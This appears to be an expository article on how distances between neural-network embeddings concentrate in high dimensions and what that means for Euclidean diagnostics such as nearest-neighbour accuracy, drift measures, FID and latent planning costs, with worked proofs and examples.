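# Distance concentration in learned representations and the reliability of Euclidean diagnostics

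## Embeddings, distances and the diagnostics built on them

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. An *embedding*, or representation, is the list, or vector, that a trained network computes for one input at any layer between input and output. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the term just as broadly. The number of entries in the vector is its *ambient dimension*, written $m$. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives 384, 768, 1,536 and 3,072 as typical dimensions for text models.

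A single coordinate of an embedding rarely has a meaning that people can name, so they look instead at the positions of embeddings relative to one another. Training tends to place similar inputs close together. In Lopez Fune's example, a sentence about a cat asleep on a sofa lands near one about a dog resting on a couch and far from one about a falling stock market. Search engines that retrieve text by meaning depend on this property. Researchers also use it to evaluate networks, by measuring how far apart two classes of image lie, which examples are neighbours, or how far an embedding has moved since an earlier version of the model.

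A *Euclidean diagnostic* is a number computed from straight-line distances between embeddings and used to judge a representation. These diagnostics take little compute, and most need no further training. But they are easy to misread, because straight-line distance depends on the number of coordinates, how unequal they are, and the scale each one acquired in training.

### Embeddings during training

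Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, each computed from a batch of examples. An *epoch* is one full pass over the training set. With 1,000 examples in batches of 50, one epoch takes 20 steps. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network saved during training. Researchers who want to follow how a representation changes keep many checkpoints, often one per epoch.

The same photograph gets a different embedding at each checkpoint because the model's parameters have changed. Some of that change reflects learning. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looks for features that emerge, persist or disappear between checkpoints during the initial training of language models. But some of the change may carry no information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that representations at different checkpoints may occupy different bases, meaning that the network may express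 the same content along different axes. Coordinate 12 at epoch 5 need not correspond to coordinate 12 at epoch 50. Retraining from scratch on identical data also changes the embedding.

### Distance as a sum over coordinates

Take two embeddings $x$ and $y$ with $m$ coordinates each. Their squared Euclidean distance is

$$d^2(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors with $m$ coordinates is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, which is Pythagoras' theorem extended to $m$ dimensions. For $x=(7,9)$ and $y=(5,5)$, the squared differences are 4 and 16, so the squared distance is 20 and the distance is about 4.5.

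No term in the squared Euclidean distance can be negative, so a difference in one coordinate never cancels a difference in another. Every coordinate has the same weight, whether it encodes the breed of the dog or the brightness of the background, so one coordinate counts for more than another only if its differences are larger. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 in every embedding makes its term 100 times larger.

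*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) classifies the ways a representation can be transformed. Reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting all the embeddings together, or adding the same vector to each one leaves the Euclidean distances between them unchanged. Multiplying every embedding by the same positive number multiplies every distance by that number. Other invertible linear maps, such as stretching a single coordinate, generally change some distances more than others.

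Researchers disagree about whether such a stretch should count as a real change. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued that it should not, because the network's next linear layer could undo it and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Simon Kornblith and colleagues answered that this standard is too permissive, because it treats all full-rank representations as equivalent when there are more coordinates than inputs, and because linear maps do affect training. I think most practitioners would grant that both sides have a point, but Raghu's observation is the harder one for Euclidean diagnostics to accommodate, since two networks can give identical answers to every input while the distances inside them differ.

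### Variance, covariance and eigenvalues

We need a few statistics of the whole set of embeddings to identify which coordinates account for the distance. The four two-dimensional embeddings $(7,9)$, $(1,3)$, $(5,5)$ and $(3,7)$ are enough to illustrate these statistics.

The *mean* of each coordinate is its average, here 4 and 6. The *variance* is the average squared deviation from the mean. The first coordinate deviates by 3, −3, 1 and −1, which gives a variance of 5, and the second also comes to 5. The *covariance* of the two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, here 4. It is positive because a point with a high first coordinate tends to have a high second one. Written together, these numbers form the covariance matrix

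$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When plotted, the four points form a long, thin shape along the rising diagonal. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ point along the perpendicular axes of that shape, and each *eigenvalue* is the variance of the points along one of those axes. Here the eigenvalues are 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one. They add up to 10, as do the variances of the two coordinates, because rotating the axes doesn't change the total variance.

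These quantities determine the average distance. If $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from the same cloud, the difference $x_i - y_i$ has mean zero and twice the variance of coordinate $i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\, d^2(x,y) = 2\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Var}(x_i) = 2\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i ,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. For the four points this gives 20. The two coordinates contribute 10 apiece, which looks like perfect balance. Counted along the eigenvectors, though, one direction supplies 18 of the 20. A check on single coordinates can therefore miss an imbalance between directions.

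Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 raises its variance to 500, about 99% of the total. The point $(7,9)$ was equally far from $(5,5)$ and $(3,7)$ before, but the squared distances are now 1,604 and 416. A linear layer that takes these points as input would give the same output as before if its second weight were divided by 10.

For real embeddings with 768 coordinates, the covariance matrix is 768 × 768 and has 768 eigenvalues. We cannot plot the cloud, but the arithmetic is the same.

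### The common diagnostics

**Class separation.** A network trained to classify should put members of one class close together and different classes far apart, and a ratio of the two distances expresses this in one number. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) introduced a version named class-distance normalised variance. For two classes with mean embeddings $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and with $V_1$ and $V_2$ the average squared distance of each class's members from their own mean, it is

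$$\frac{V_1 + V_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2},$$

so a smaller value means tighter and better separated classes. The title refers to neural collapse, the tendency of this spread within classes to shrink toward zero, relative to the gaps between them, late in training.

Measures of collapse are Euclidean in different ways. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts the plain ratio of squared distances with an older quantity, $\mathrm{Tr}[\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W]$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and the dagger marks a generalised inverse. The older quantity compares the spread within and between classes direction by direction, while the plain ratio first sums over all directions. Measures of this family remain in use. For example, *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*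 (2026), a study of texture classifiers, plots a normalised within-class variance against test accuracy.

To measure **nearest-neighbour accuracy**, the researcher freezes the network, embeds a labelled training set, and classifies each test example by a vote among its $k$ nearest training embeddings. If the vote is usually right, the neighbourhoods reflect the labels. The details vary between papers. *Less Is More* (2026), on satellite images, uses Euclidean distance with equal votes, and uses validation data to choose $k$ (from 1 to 20) and whether to scale each embedding to length one first. *Masked Swingers* (2026), on image encoders trained without labels, standardises each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then scales the vectors to length one and gives closer neighbours a larger vote.

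Scaling to length one ties Euclidean distance to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, since for unit vectors

$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(x,y).$$

The two measures then rank neighbours identically. Standardising the coordinates is a much bigger change because it can alter which points are neighbours. Two papers that both report "k-NN accuracy" may therefore have measured distance differently.

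**Drift between checkpoints.** To find out how far a representation moved, one passes the same fixed inputs through both checkpoints and compares the matching vectors. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, do this after each of a sequence of tasks and report drift as one minus the average cosine. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, studies language models that keep on learning, and uses a relative distance. If $h(x)$ is the embedding of input $x$ before an update and $h'(x)$ the embedding after it,

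$$r = \left(\frac{\sum_x \lVert h'(x)-h(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert h(x)\rVert^2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

For a single input, Wu splits the square of this drift ratio exactly into a part due to length, $(\rho-1)^2$, and a part due to direction, $2\rho(1-c)$, where $\rho$ is the new length divided by the old and $c$ is the cosine between the two vectors. An embedding that doubles in length without turning has a drift of 100%, and so does one that keeps its length and turns by 60 degrees. Distinguishing these two cases requires looking at the two parts separately.

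Wu has good reason to care about both, because the models in that study keep their final layer frozen, so any movement of the vectors feeding it can change the output. Wu also treats centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares the pattern of similarities among inputs, as only an auxiliary statistic, because rotating all the embeddings or multiplying them by one number leaves CKA unchanged but would alter what a frozen layer computes. The argument is much weaker where the later layers are free to adapt, since a large drift may then reflect little more than a change of axes.

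**Distances between whole sets.** A generator of images has no single right answer to compare with, so evaluators compare a set of its outputs with a set of real images. *MIND* (2026) describes the usual recipe. A pretrained image classifier, typically Inception-v3, turns every image into an embedding with 2,048 coordinates, and some statistical distance then compares the two clouds. The best known is the Fréchet distance, which goes by the name FID when the embeddings are Inception's. It summarises each cloud by its mean and covariance only. Along a single axis it reduces to

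$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2,$$

the squared difference in mean plus the squared difference in standard deviation, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, show that the full distance, too, is a sum of one contribution per direction for any choice of perpendicular axes, and they apply the decomposition to images, videos and protein structures.

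**Latent distance as a planning cost.** A *world model* is a network that predicts what will happen after an action, and some world models predict only the embedding of the future scene, without drawing it. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies a picture of the goal. The planner proposes many sequences of actions, predicts the embedding that each would lead to, and scores each sequence by the squared Euclidean distance from that embedding to the embedding of the goal picture. It then samples new sequences around the best ones and repeats. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from a similar cost, the mean squared difference over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, so each score averages 327,680 terms.

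The planner uses only the order of the scores, which dividing the sum by 327,680 doesn't change. It relies on a smaller distance meaning a better plan. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption that a state whose embedding is closer to the goal's embedding is also closer to the goal in the environment. The paper lists several other planners that depend on this assumption, some of which use the sum of absolute differences instead of the Euclidean distance. Of the listed uses of distance, planning is the only one where a misleading distance directly makes a machine do the wrong thing.

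### The linear probe as a comparison

Researchers often report these numbers alongside the results of a *linear probe*, a linear model trained on frozen embeddings to predict a known property. A probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and learns the weights, so it can give a large weight to a useful coordinate with small values and almost none to an irrelevant coordinate with large values. Euclidean distance weights all coordinates equally. Rescaling a coordinate need not hurt a probe, since its weight can adjust to compensate, though in practice a penalty on large weights makes the probe somewhat sensitive to scale.

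A probe needs labels and some tuning, which is part of the appeal of a nearest-neighbour vote. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also stresses that a probe tests whether a linear model can read the property off the embedding, which is narrower than testing whether the information is there. Still, if a probe finds the classes easily and the distances do not, the distance is probably the problem.

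### Three questions to ask of a distance

If a diagnostic is poor or changes between epochs, one should ask three questions about the distances before drawing any conclusion about the network.

1. Are the distances nearly equal? When very many comparable and unrelated terms go into the sum, their ups and downs average out, and the nearest point may be hardly nearer than the farthest. The name for this is distance concentration.
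2. Do a few coordinates decide them? If some coordinates vary far more than the others, the sum is in effect a sum over those few, and the rest of the embedding has almost no say.
3. Did the scale of the coordinates change between measurements? A distance at epoch 50 may exceed the one at epoch 5 because the numbers grew, with the arrangement of the points just as it was.

Nearly equal distances and the dominance of a few coordinates are both properties of a single set of embeddings, but a dominant coordinate works against concentration, which requires many terms of similar size. A change of scale arises only between two measurements, each of which may be sound by itself. It does not affect an evaluation of image generators with one fixed Inception network, because the same network embeds every image, but it can affect a comparison of an encoder with its own earlier checkpoint.

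Each of these problems needs a different repair. Discarding directions that carry only noise, or training a projection that keeps the relevant ones, may reduce concentration. Standardising can correct for a dominant coordinate, and expressing both checkpoints in common units can correct for a change of scale. The wrong repair can do harm. For example, standardising makes the terms of the sum more alike, which is the condition under which distances concentrate, so standardising when distances are already too similar may well make them more so. Lopez Fune allows for this by running the simulations on every synthetic dataset twice, once raw and once standardised, to separate the effect of dimension from the effect of uneven coordinates.

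## Distance concentration and the conditions for it

In the 1990s, database researchers had index structures that could find the stored vector nearest to a query without reading every vector, but these were often slower than scanning the whole dataset when the vectors had ten or more coordinates. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues attributed this to the data rather than the indexes. They proved that, for a wide class of datasets, the farthest point becomes hardly farther from the query than the nearest one as the number of coordinates grows.

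A nearest-neighbour query is unstable, for a chosen margin $\varepsilon$, if most of the data lie within $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the distance from the query point to its nearest neighbour. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the nearest neighbour is 60 units away, the query is unstable if most of the other points lie within 63 units of the query point.

### The theorem and its proof

For each $m = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ there is a distribution of data points and a distribution of queries. Draw $n$ independent data points $P_1, \ldots, P_n$ and one query $Q$, independent of them, and let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the distances from the query to the nearest and farthest of the $n$ points. The number $n$ stays fixed while $m$ grows. For any constant $p > 0$, the relative variance is

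$$RV_m = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left[d_m(P,Q)^p\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[d_m(P,Q)^p\right]\right)^2}.$$

The theorem is that if $RV_m \to 0$ as $m \to \infty$, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$

$$\Pr\left[D_{\max} \le (1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}\right] \to 1.$$

Usually $m$ is the number of coordinates, $d_m$ is the Euclidean distance, and $p = 2$ is the convenient choice. The proof does not depend on these choices and works for any nonnegative function $d_m$.

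The proof has two steps. Divide each distance, raised to the power $p$, by its expected value:

$$V = \frac{d_m(P,Q)^p}{\mathbb{E}\left[d_m(P,Q)^p\right]}.$$

This ratio has mean 1, and its variance is exactly $RV_m$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray from its mean, then gives

$$\Pr\left[\,|V - 1| > \eta\,\right] \le \frac{RV_m}{\eta^2}$$

for any tolerance $\eta$. As $RV_m$ goes to zero, the distance from the query to any one data point almost surely settles at its typical value.

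The second step extends this to all $n$ points together. The chance that at least one of the $n$ ratios strays by more than $\eta$ is at most $n\,RV_m/\eta^2$, which still goes to zero because $n$ is fixed. If none strays, every ratio lies between $1-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, so

$$\frac{D_{\max}}{D_{\min}} \le \left(\frac{1+\eta}{1-\eta}\right)^{1/p},$$

and a small enough $\eta$ brings the right-hand side below $1+\varepsilon$. Beyer and colleagues reach the same point through a general theorem about limits of continuous functions. Their printed proof drops the power $p$ along the way, a slip that taking the $p$-th root repairs.

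The theorem describes a limit as the dimension grows, but a trained network has a single ambient dimension, so on real embeddings one can only check whether the relative variance is small at that dimension. The theorem also does not imply that the nearest neighbour is the wrong one. Beyer and colleagues call unstable queries meaningless because feature vectors only approximate the objects they describe, and a gap between distances that is smaller than the approximation error carries no information. Their argument depends on the size of that error, which the theorem does not address.

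### Data that meet the condition and data that do not

Independent, identically distributed coordinates satisfy the condition. It fails when each point's coordinates are all equal, because the points lie on a diagonal line and the search is one-dimensional however many coordinates the vectors have.

Beyer and colleagues also give examples in which the coordinates are dependent but the relative variance still goes to zero. In one, each coordinate is half the previous coordinate plus independent noise, and the noise grows from one coordinate to the next. Every coordinate correlates with every other, and their variances differ. In another, points are spread uniformly over the surface of a cube in $m$ dimensions, where the coordinates are not independent and the usual law of large numbers does not apply.

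Their most instructive example has independent normal coordinates, with coordinate $i$ having variance $1/i$. The expected squared distance is $2(1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1m)$, which grows without limit, while its variance is $8(1 + \tfrac14 + \cdots + \tfrac1{m^2})$, which never exceeds 13.2. The relative variance therefore goes to zero, though extremely slowly. At $m = 1{,}000$ it is about 0.059, the value that 34 coordinates of equal variance would give. If the variances shrink a little faster, as $1/i^2$, the expected squared distance stops growing, the relative variance settles near 0.8 and the condition fails. Whether distances concentrate therefore depends on how fast the variances fall as well as on the number of coordinates.

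Clustered data can also avoid distance concentration. If every query is guaranteed to fall inside one of several tight clusters, the members of that cluster are much nearer to it than any other points. Distances within the cluster may still be nearly equal, so it makes more sense to return the whole cluster than its nearest member. If queries can fall outside the clusters, the choice of nearest cluster becomes unstable too. A well-trained classifier produces clusters of this kind for familiar inputs, which is one reason nearest-neighbour accuracy can be high in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

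To test how quickly distances concentrate as dimension grows, Beyer and colleagues generated a million points and averaged $D_{\max}/D_{\min}$ over 1,000 queries. With independent uniform coordinates, the ratio was around $10^7$ in one dimension. It had fallen by six orders of magnitude by ten dimensions, and by twenty the farthest point was only four times as far away as the nearest. The correlated example with growing noise gave almost the same curve. Points on a two-dimensional plane inside the larger space kept the contrast of two-dimensional data as the dimension of that space increased. Based on these results, they warned that the distinction between nearest and farthest points may blur with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

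A factor of four is far from equality, but whether it is enough depends on the errors in the vectors. The real dataset, colour histograms of about 13,500 images reduced from 256 to 64 coordinates, had more contrast than the uniform points had at only twenty coordinates. Half of the images lay within three times the nearest-neighbour distance for only 15% of queries.

### The converse

Beyer and colleagues gave a sufficient condition, so their theorem does not apply when the relative variance fails to tend to zero. Durrant and Kabán proved the converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*. If the sample is large enough for the expected value $\mathbb{E}[d^p]$ to lie between the smallest and largest sampled values of $d^p$, and $D_{\max}/D_{\min}$ tends to 1, then the relative variance tends to zero.

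The proof is a squeeze. Because the expected value lies between the sampled extremes, every sampled distance satisfies

$$\frac{D_{\min}^p}{D_{\max}^p} \le \frac{d^p}{\mathbb{E}[d^p]} \le \frac{D_{\max}^p}{D_{\min}^p}.$$

Both outer terms tend to 1, so the middle one does too. The assumption about sample size is needed because otherwise all the sampled distances could fall on the same side of the expected value, close to each other but far from it. The last step, from a ratio that tends to 1 to a variance that tends to 0, also requires that there be no rare, enormous distances, since one extreme value in a million can keep the variance large. Gaussian data meet this requirement. Giannella (2009) reports in *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* that Hsu and Chen also proved the condition necessary and sufficient when the number of points is fixed.

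The practical gain is that one number settles the matter in both directions. If the relative variance does not go to zero, neither does the gap between nearest and farthest. Durrant and Kabán also expand the number into its parts. Writing $\delta_i$ for the difference between two points in coordinate $i$,

$$RV_m = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathrm{Cov}\left(|\delta_i|^p, |\delta_j|^p\right)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbb{E}|\delta_i|^p\;\mathbb{E}|\delta_j|^p}.$$

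Both sums have $m^2$ terms, and all of those in the denominator are positive. With independent coordinates, only the $m$ terms with $i=j$ are nonzero in the numerator, so the ratio falls as $1/m$. In a chain, where each coordinate correlates noticeably only with a few neighbours, the numerator is still of order $m$, so the ratio still falls roughly as $1/m$. Distances avoid concentrating only if correlation is widespread, as when a few hidden factors drive most of the coordinates.

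### How fast independent coordinates concentrate

For independent coordinates the rate takes only a few lines. Let $Z_i = (x_i - y_i)^2$ be the contribution of coordinate $i$ to the squared distance, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The squared distance is a sum of $m$ such terms, so its mean is $m\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. Dividing the second by the first gives $\sigma/(\mu\sqrt{m})$. Taking a square root halves small relative deviations, as a number 2% above 100 has a root about 1% above 10. For the distance itself, then,

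$$\mathbb{E}[d] \approx \sqrt{m\mu}, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(d) \approx \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{\mu}}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{SD}(d)}{\mathbb{E}[d]} \approx \frac{\sigma}{2\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Distances concentrate because their average grows with $m$ while their standard deviation does not depend on it. In *The Concentration of Fractional Distances*, François, Wertz and Verleysen credit this result to Demartines, who proved it in a 1994 thesis.

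For standard Gaussian data, the difference between two independent points in each coordinate has variance 2, so $Z_i$ has mean 2 and variance 8. The formulas give a mean distance of $\sqrt{2m}$ and a standard deviation of 1.

| Coordinates $m$ | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.93 | 52% |
| 8 | 3.88 | 0.98 | 25% |
| 32 | 7.94 | 1.00 | 13% |
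| 128 | 15.97 | 1.00 | 6.3% |
| 768 | 39.18 | 1.00 | 2.6% |
| 2,048 | 63.99 | 1.00 | 1.6% |

At 2,048 coordinates, nearly every pair of points is 64 units apart, give or take one or two. Distances from a single query vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.87, because a quarter of the variance of the squared distance comes from the query's own length, which shifts all its distances together. Among 1,000 random points, the nearest to the query would be about 61 units away and the farthest about 67. The relative contrast, defined as the difference between these two distances divided by the nearest, is then about 0.09.

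The variation in distances at a given $m$ depends on the factor $\sigma/2\mu$, and heavy tails make that factor larger. It is 0.71 for Gaussian coordinates and about 3.8 for lognormal coordinates whose logarithms are standard normal, so the lognormal data need about 29 times as many coordinates to concentrate to the same degree. Standardising the coordinates does not change this, because it does not change the shape of their distribution.

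### The number of points

The theorem holds the number of points fixed, but nearest-neighbour evaluations use from a thousand to many millions of stored embeddings. With more points, one is more likely to fall unusually close to the query. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (He, Kumar and Chang, 2012) quantifies this effect using relative contrast, the mean distance divided by the nearest distance. A value near 1 means that the nearest neighbour is little closer than a random point.

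Their derivation assumes independent coordinates, none of which dominates the sum. The $p$-th power of the distance, divided by its mean, then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and a small standard deviation $\sigma'$. The nearest of $n$ points should sit at the value below which one expects to find exactly one point, which is the value that a normal variable undercuts with probability $1/n$. Apart from a small correction that keeps distances from going negative, this gives

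$$\frac{D_{\text{mean}}}{D_{\min}} \approx \left[1 + \sigma'\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\right]^{-1/p},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1/n)$ is that point on the standard normal curve, a negative number. For a thousand points it is −3.1, for a million −4.8 and for a billion −6.0. It grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of $n$.

In the Gaussian example with 2,048 coordinates, $\sigma'$ is about 0.027 for a single query, so the contrast is 1.045 with a thousand points, 1.071 with a million and 1.093 with a billion. Making the database a million times larger moves the nearest neighbour from 4% below the average distance to 8% below it. Simulations by He and colleagues on uniform data showed the same pattern, with contrast rising as the database grew, but more slowly at 60 dimensions than at 30. In principle the contrast grows without limit as $n$ increases, whatever the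 dimension. Giannella's theorems indicate how many points that would take. For data that fill the unit cube without extreme peaks, queries stay unstable so long as $n$ grows more slowly than exponentially in $m$. The guarantee of instability no longer holds for a large set of queries once $n$ exceeds $[4(1+\varepsilon)]^m$, which is more than $10^{462}$ points with 768 coordinates.

He and colleagues also measured four sets of image features, each with 95,000 vectors. The Euclidean contrast was 4.2 for a set with 128 coordinates and 1.8 for one with 384, but 4.8 for colour histograms with 1,382 coordinates, of which fewer than 3% were nonzero in a typical image. Distances between sparse vectors concentrate less than distances between dense ones, so the number of coordinates alone is a poor guide to concentration.

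Both versions of relative contrast depend on how many points the researcher happened to store. A contrast of 1.3 on a database of 10,000 embeddings and one of 1.4 on ten million may describe equally concentrated spaces. François and colleagues preferred the standard deviation of the distance divided by its mean for this reason, since it belongs to the distribution and not to the sample. (They call it the relative variance, though it is closer to the square root of the quantity that Beyer and colleagues used.)

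### Whether another exponent helps

Euclidean distance is one member of a family. The Minkowski distance with exponent $p$ is

$$d_p(x,y) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} |x_i - y_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

which gives the Euclidean distance at $p=2$ and the sum of absolute differences, or Manhattan distance, at $p=1$. A small exponent reduces the influence of coordinates with large differences. Below $p=1$ the triangle inequality fails, so the result is no longer a distance in the strict sense, but one can still rank neighbours by it.

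Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, proved that the absolute gap between the farthest and nearest distances scales as $m^{1/p - 1/2}$. The gap widens as $\sqrt{m}$ with Manhattan distance, tends to a constant with Euclidean distance, and tends to zero with exponents of 3 and above. The relative contrast still goes to zero for every exponent, because the nearest distance grows as $m^{1/p}$, which is faster than the gap by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$.

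In 2001 the same three researchers, as Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, asked whether exponents below 1 might do better still. For two points with uniform coordinates, they showed that the relative contrast approaches

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{1}{2p+1}},$$

with $C$ the same for all exponents. The second factor is 0.45 for the Euclidean distance, 0.58 for Manhattan and 0.71 for $p = 1/2$. It can never exceed 1, so the most that any exponent can gain over the Euclidean distance on uniform data is a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. Contrast falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$, which makes this gain worth a fivefold cut in dimension. An embedding with 2,048 uniform coordinates would behave, at best, like one with 410.

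Their experimental results looked more encouraging than the formula. On six synthetic clusters in 20 dimensions, k-means clustering put 99% of points in the right cluster with $p = 0.3$ and 89% with the Euclidean distance. On five public classification datasets, they counted how often a point's nearest neighbours shared its label, and small exponents generally gave higher counts. On the musk dataset, the count was 998 for $p = 0.1$, 405 for the Euclidean distance and 140 for random choice.

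François and colleagues replied in 2007 with a general formula. For independent, identically distributed coordinates and any $p > 0$,

$$\sqrt{m}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{SD}(d_p)}{\mathbb{E}[d_p]} \to \frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{\sigma_p}{\mu_p},$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of $|x_i - y_i|^p$ for a single coordinate. Every exponent therefore concentrates at the rate $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the choice of $p$ affects only the constant. For Gaussian coordinates the constant is 0.71 at $p=2$ and rises to 1.11 as $p$ approaches zero, an even smaller gain than on uniform data. On other distributions the constant can move the other way. François and colleagues built an example from two Gaussian clusters in which exponents between 8 and 30 concentrate less than fractional ones.

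They also went back to two of the datasets that Aggarwal and colleagues used. On the breast cancer data, relative contrast was consistently higher for large exponents than for fractional ones. Yet in the 2001 experiment on the same data, the count of matching labels fell steadily as the exponent grew, from 5,299 at $p = 0.1$ to 5,052 for the Euclidean distance and 4,172 at $p = 10$. Higher contrast came with worse neighbours, which I think is the most useful result of the dispute because it shows that a distance can spread points apart along differences unrelated to the label.

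Small exponents are useful when noise changes a few coordinates a great deal and leaves the others alone. François and colleagues took 600 photographs of 200 people, set random pixels to black or white, and checked which exponent most often retrieved another picture of the same person. In 86 of 100 short trials, it was $p = 1/2$. When the noise is Gaussian and affects every coordinate a little, the Euclidean distance does better. They advise choosing the exponent by how well it retrieves relevant neighbours, rather than to reduce concentration.

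That left the possibility of choosing a smaller exponent as the dimension grows, to stay ahead of the concentration. Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, closed it for a broad class of data. If the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, have tails that are not too heavy, and do not fall too often very near zero, then

$$\Pr\left[\,1-\delta \le \frac{\lVert x\rVert_p}{(m\mu_p)^{1/p}} \le 1+\delta\,\right] \ge 1 - 2e^{-m f(\delta)},$$

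where $\lVert x\rVert_p$ is the Minkowski length of a random vector $x$, $\mu_p$ is now the mean of $|x_i|^p$, and $f(\delta)$ is positive and does not depend on $p$. Applied to the difference between two points, this covers distances. The class includes the uniform data on which the case for fractional exponents rested.

The exceptions involve values at or very near zero. Suppose each coordinate difference is exactly zero with some fixed probability. As $p$ shrinks, $|x_i - y_i|^p$ approaches 1 for every nonzero difference, so the sum approaches a count of the coordinates in which the points differ. Raising that count to the power $1/p$ magnifies its small fluctuations without limit. Tyukin and colleagues prove that such distributions lie arbitrarily close to any bounded distribution with independent, identically distributed coordinates, so a tiny change to the data can make the concentration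 disappear. But the resulting contrast depends only on how many coordinates match exactly, and most trained embeddings consist of dense real numbers that almost never match. Layers that replace negative values with zero are an exception, and there the count might be informative.

### The 2026 simulations

Lopez Fune (2026) examined several of these results together in simulations. The datasets had 500 points each, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions, with coordinates drawn from seven distributions: Gaussian, uniform, Poisson, beta, lognormal, Student-t and a sparse one with only 5% of entries nonzero. The ratio of the standard deviation of the pairwise distances to their mean fell with dimension, in line with the $1/\sqrt{m}$ formula. After standardisation, it decayed in the same pattern for all seven distributions. The relative contrast between the farthest and the nearest point also dropped quickly.

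The standard deviation of cosine similarity also fell as $1/\sqrt{m}$, and beyond about 100 dimensions the standardised distributions gave nearly identical cosines, all close to zero. Lopez Fune takes this as a warning for systems that retrieve text by embedding, since their vectors have more than 100 dimensions. However, the vectors in these simulations did not come from a trained model, and their coordinates were independent by construction. The $1/\sqrt{m}$ rate follows from that independence, so the simulations confirm the formula but do not test whether it applies to a trained network.

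## Why trained embeddings concentrate less than their dimension suggests

Unlike the coordinates in Lopez Fune's simulations, the coordinates of a trained network's embeddings are not independent. The network computes them all from the same input through the same layers, so many of them rise and fall together. Two coordinates that always move together add as much to the average squared distance as two independent ones, but their fluctuations never cancel. Distances between embeddings with 2,048 correlated coordinates can therefore concentrate as little as if the embeddings had only a few dozen independent ones.

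### The participation ratio

For Gaussian embeddings the effect has an exact formula, which Sao (2026), in *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry*, derives from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent draws from a Gaussian with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_m$. Their difference is Gaussian with twice the covariance. Rotating the axes onto the eigenvectors leaves the distance as it was and makes the coordinates of the difference independent, so

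$$d^2(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} 2\lambda_i\, g_i^2,$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard normal variables. Each $g_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2. The mean of the squared distance is therefore $2\sum\lambda_i$ and its variance $8\sum\lambda_i^2$, and the relative variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[d^2]}{(\mathbb{E}[d^2])^2} = \frac{8\sum\lambda_i^2}{4\left(\sum\lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{2}{PR}, \qquad PR = \frac{\left(\sum\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2}.$$

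$PR$ is the *participation ratio*, a measure of effective dimension that *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by Bell and Dean. It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and $m$ when the variance is the same in all $m$ directions. The four points in the earlier example, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, have a participation ratio of $100/82$, or about 1.2. The thousand independent coordinates with variances $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \ldots$ have a participation ratio of 34, which is why they concentrate like 34 coordinates with equal variance.

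The distance itself has about half the relative spread of its square, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{SD}(d)}{\mathbb{E}[d]} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,PR}}.$$

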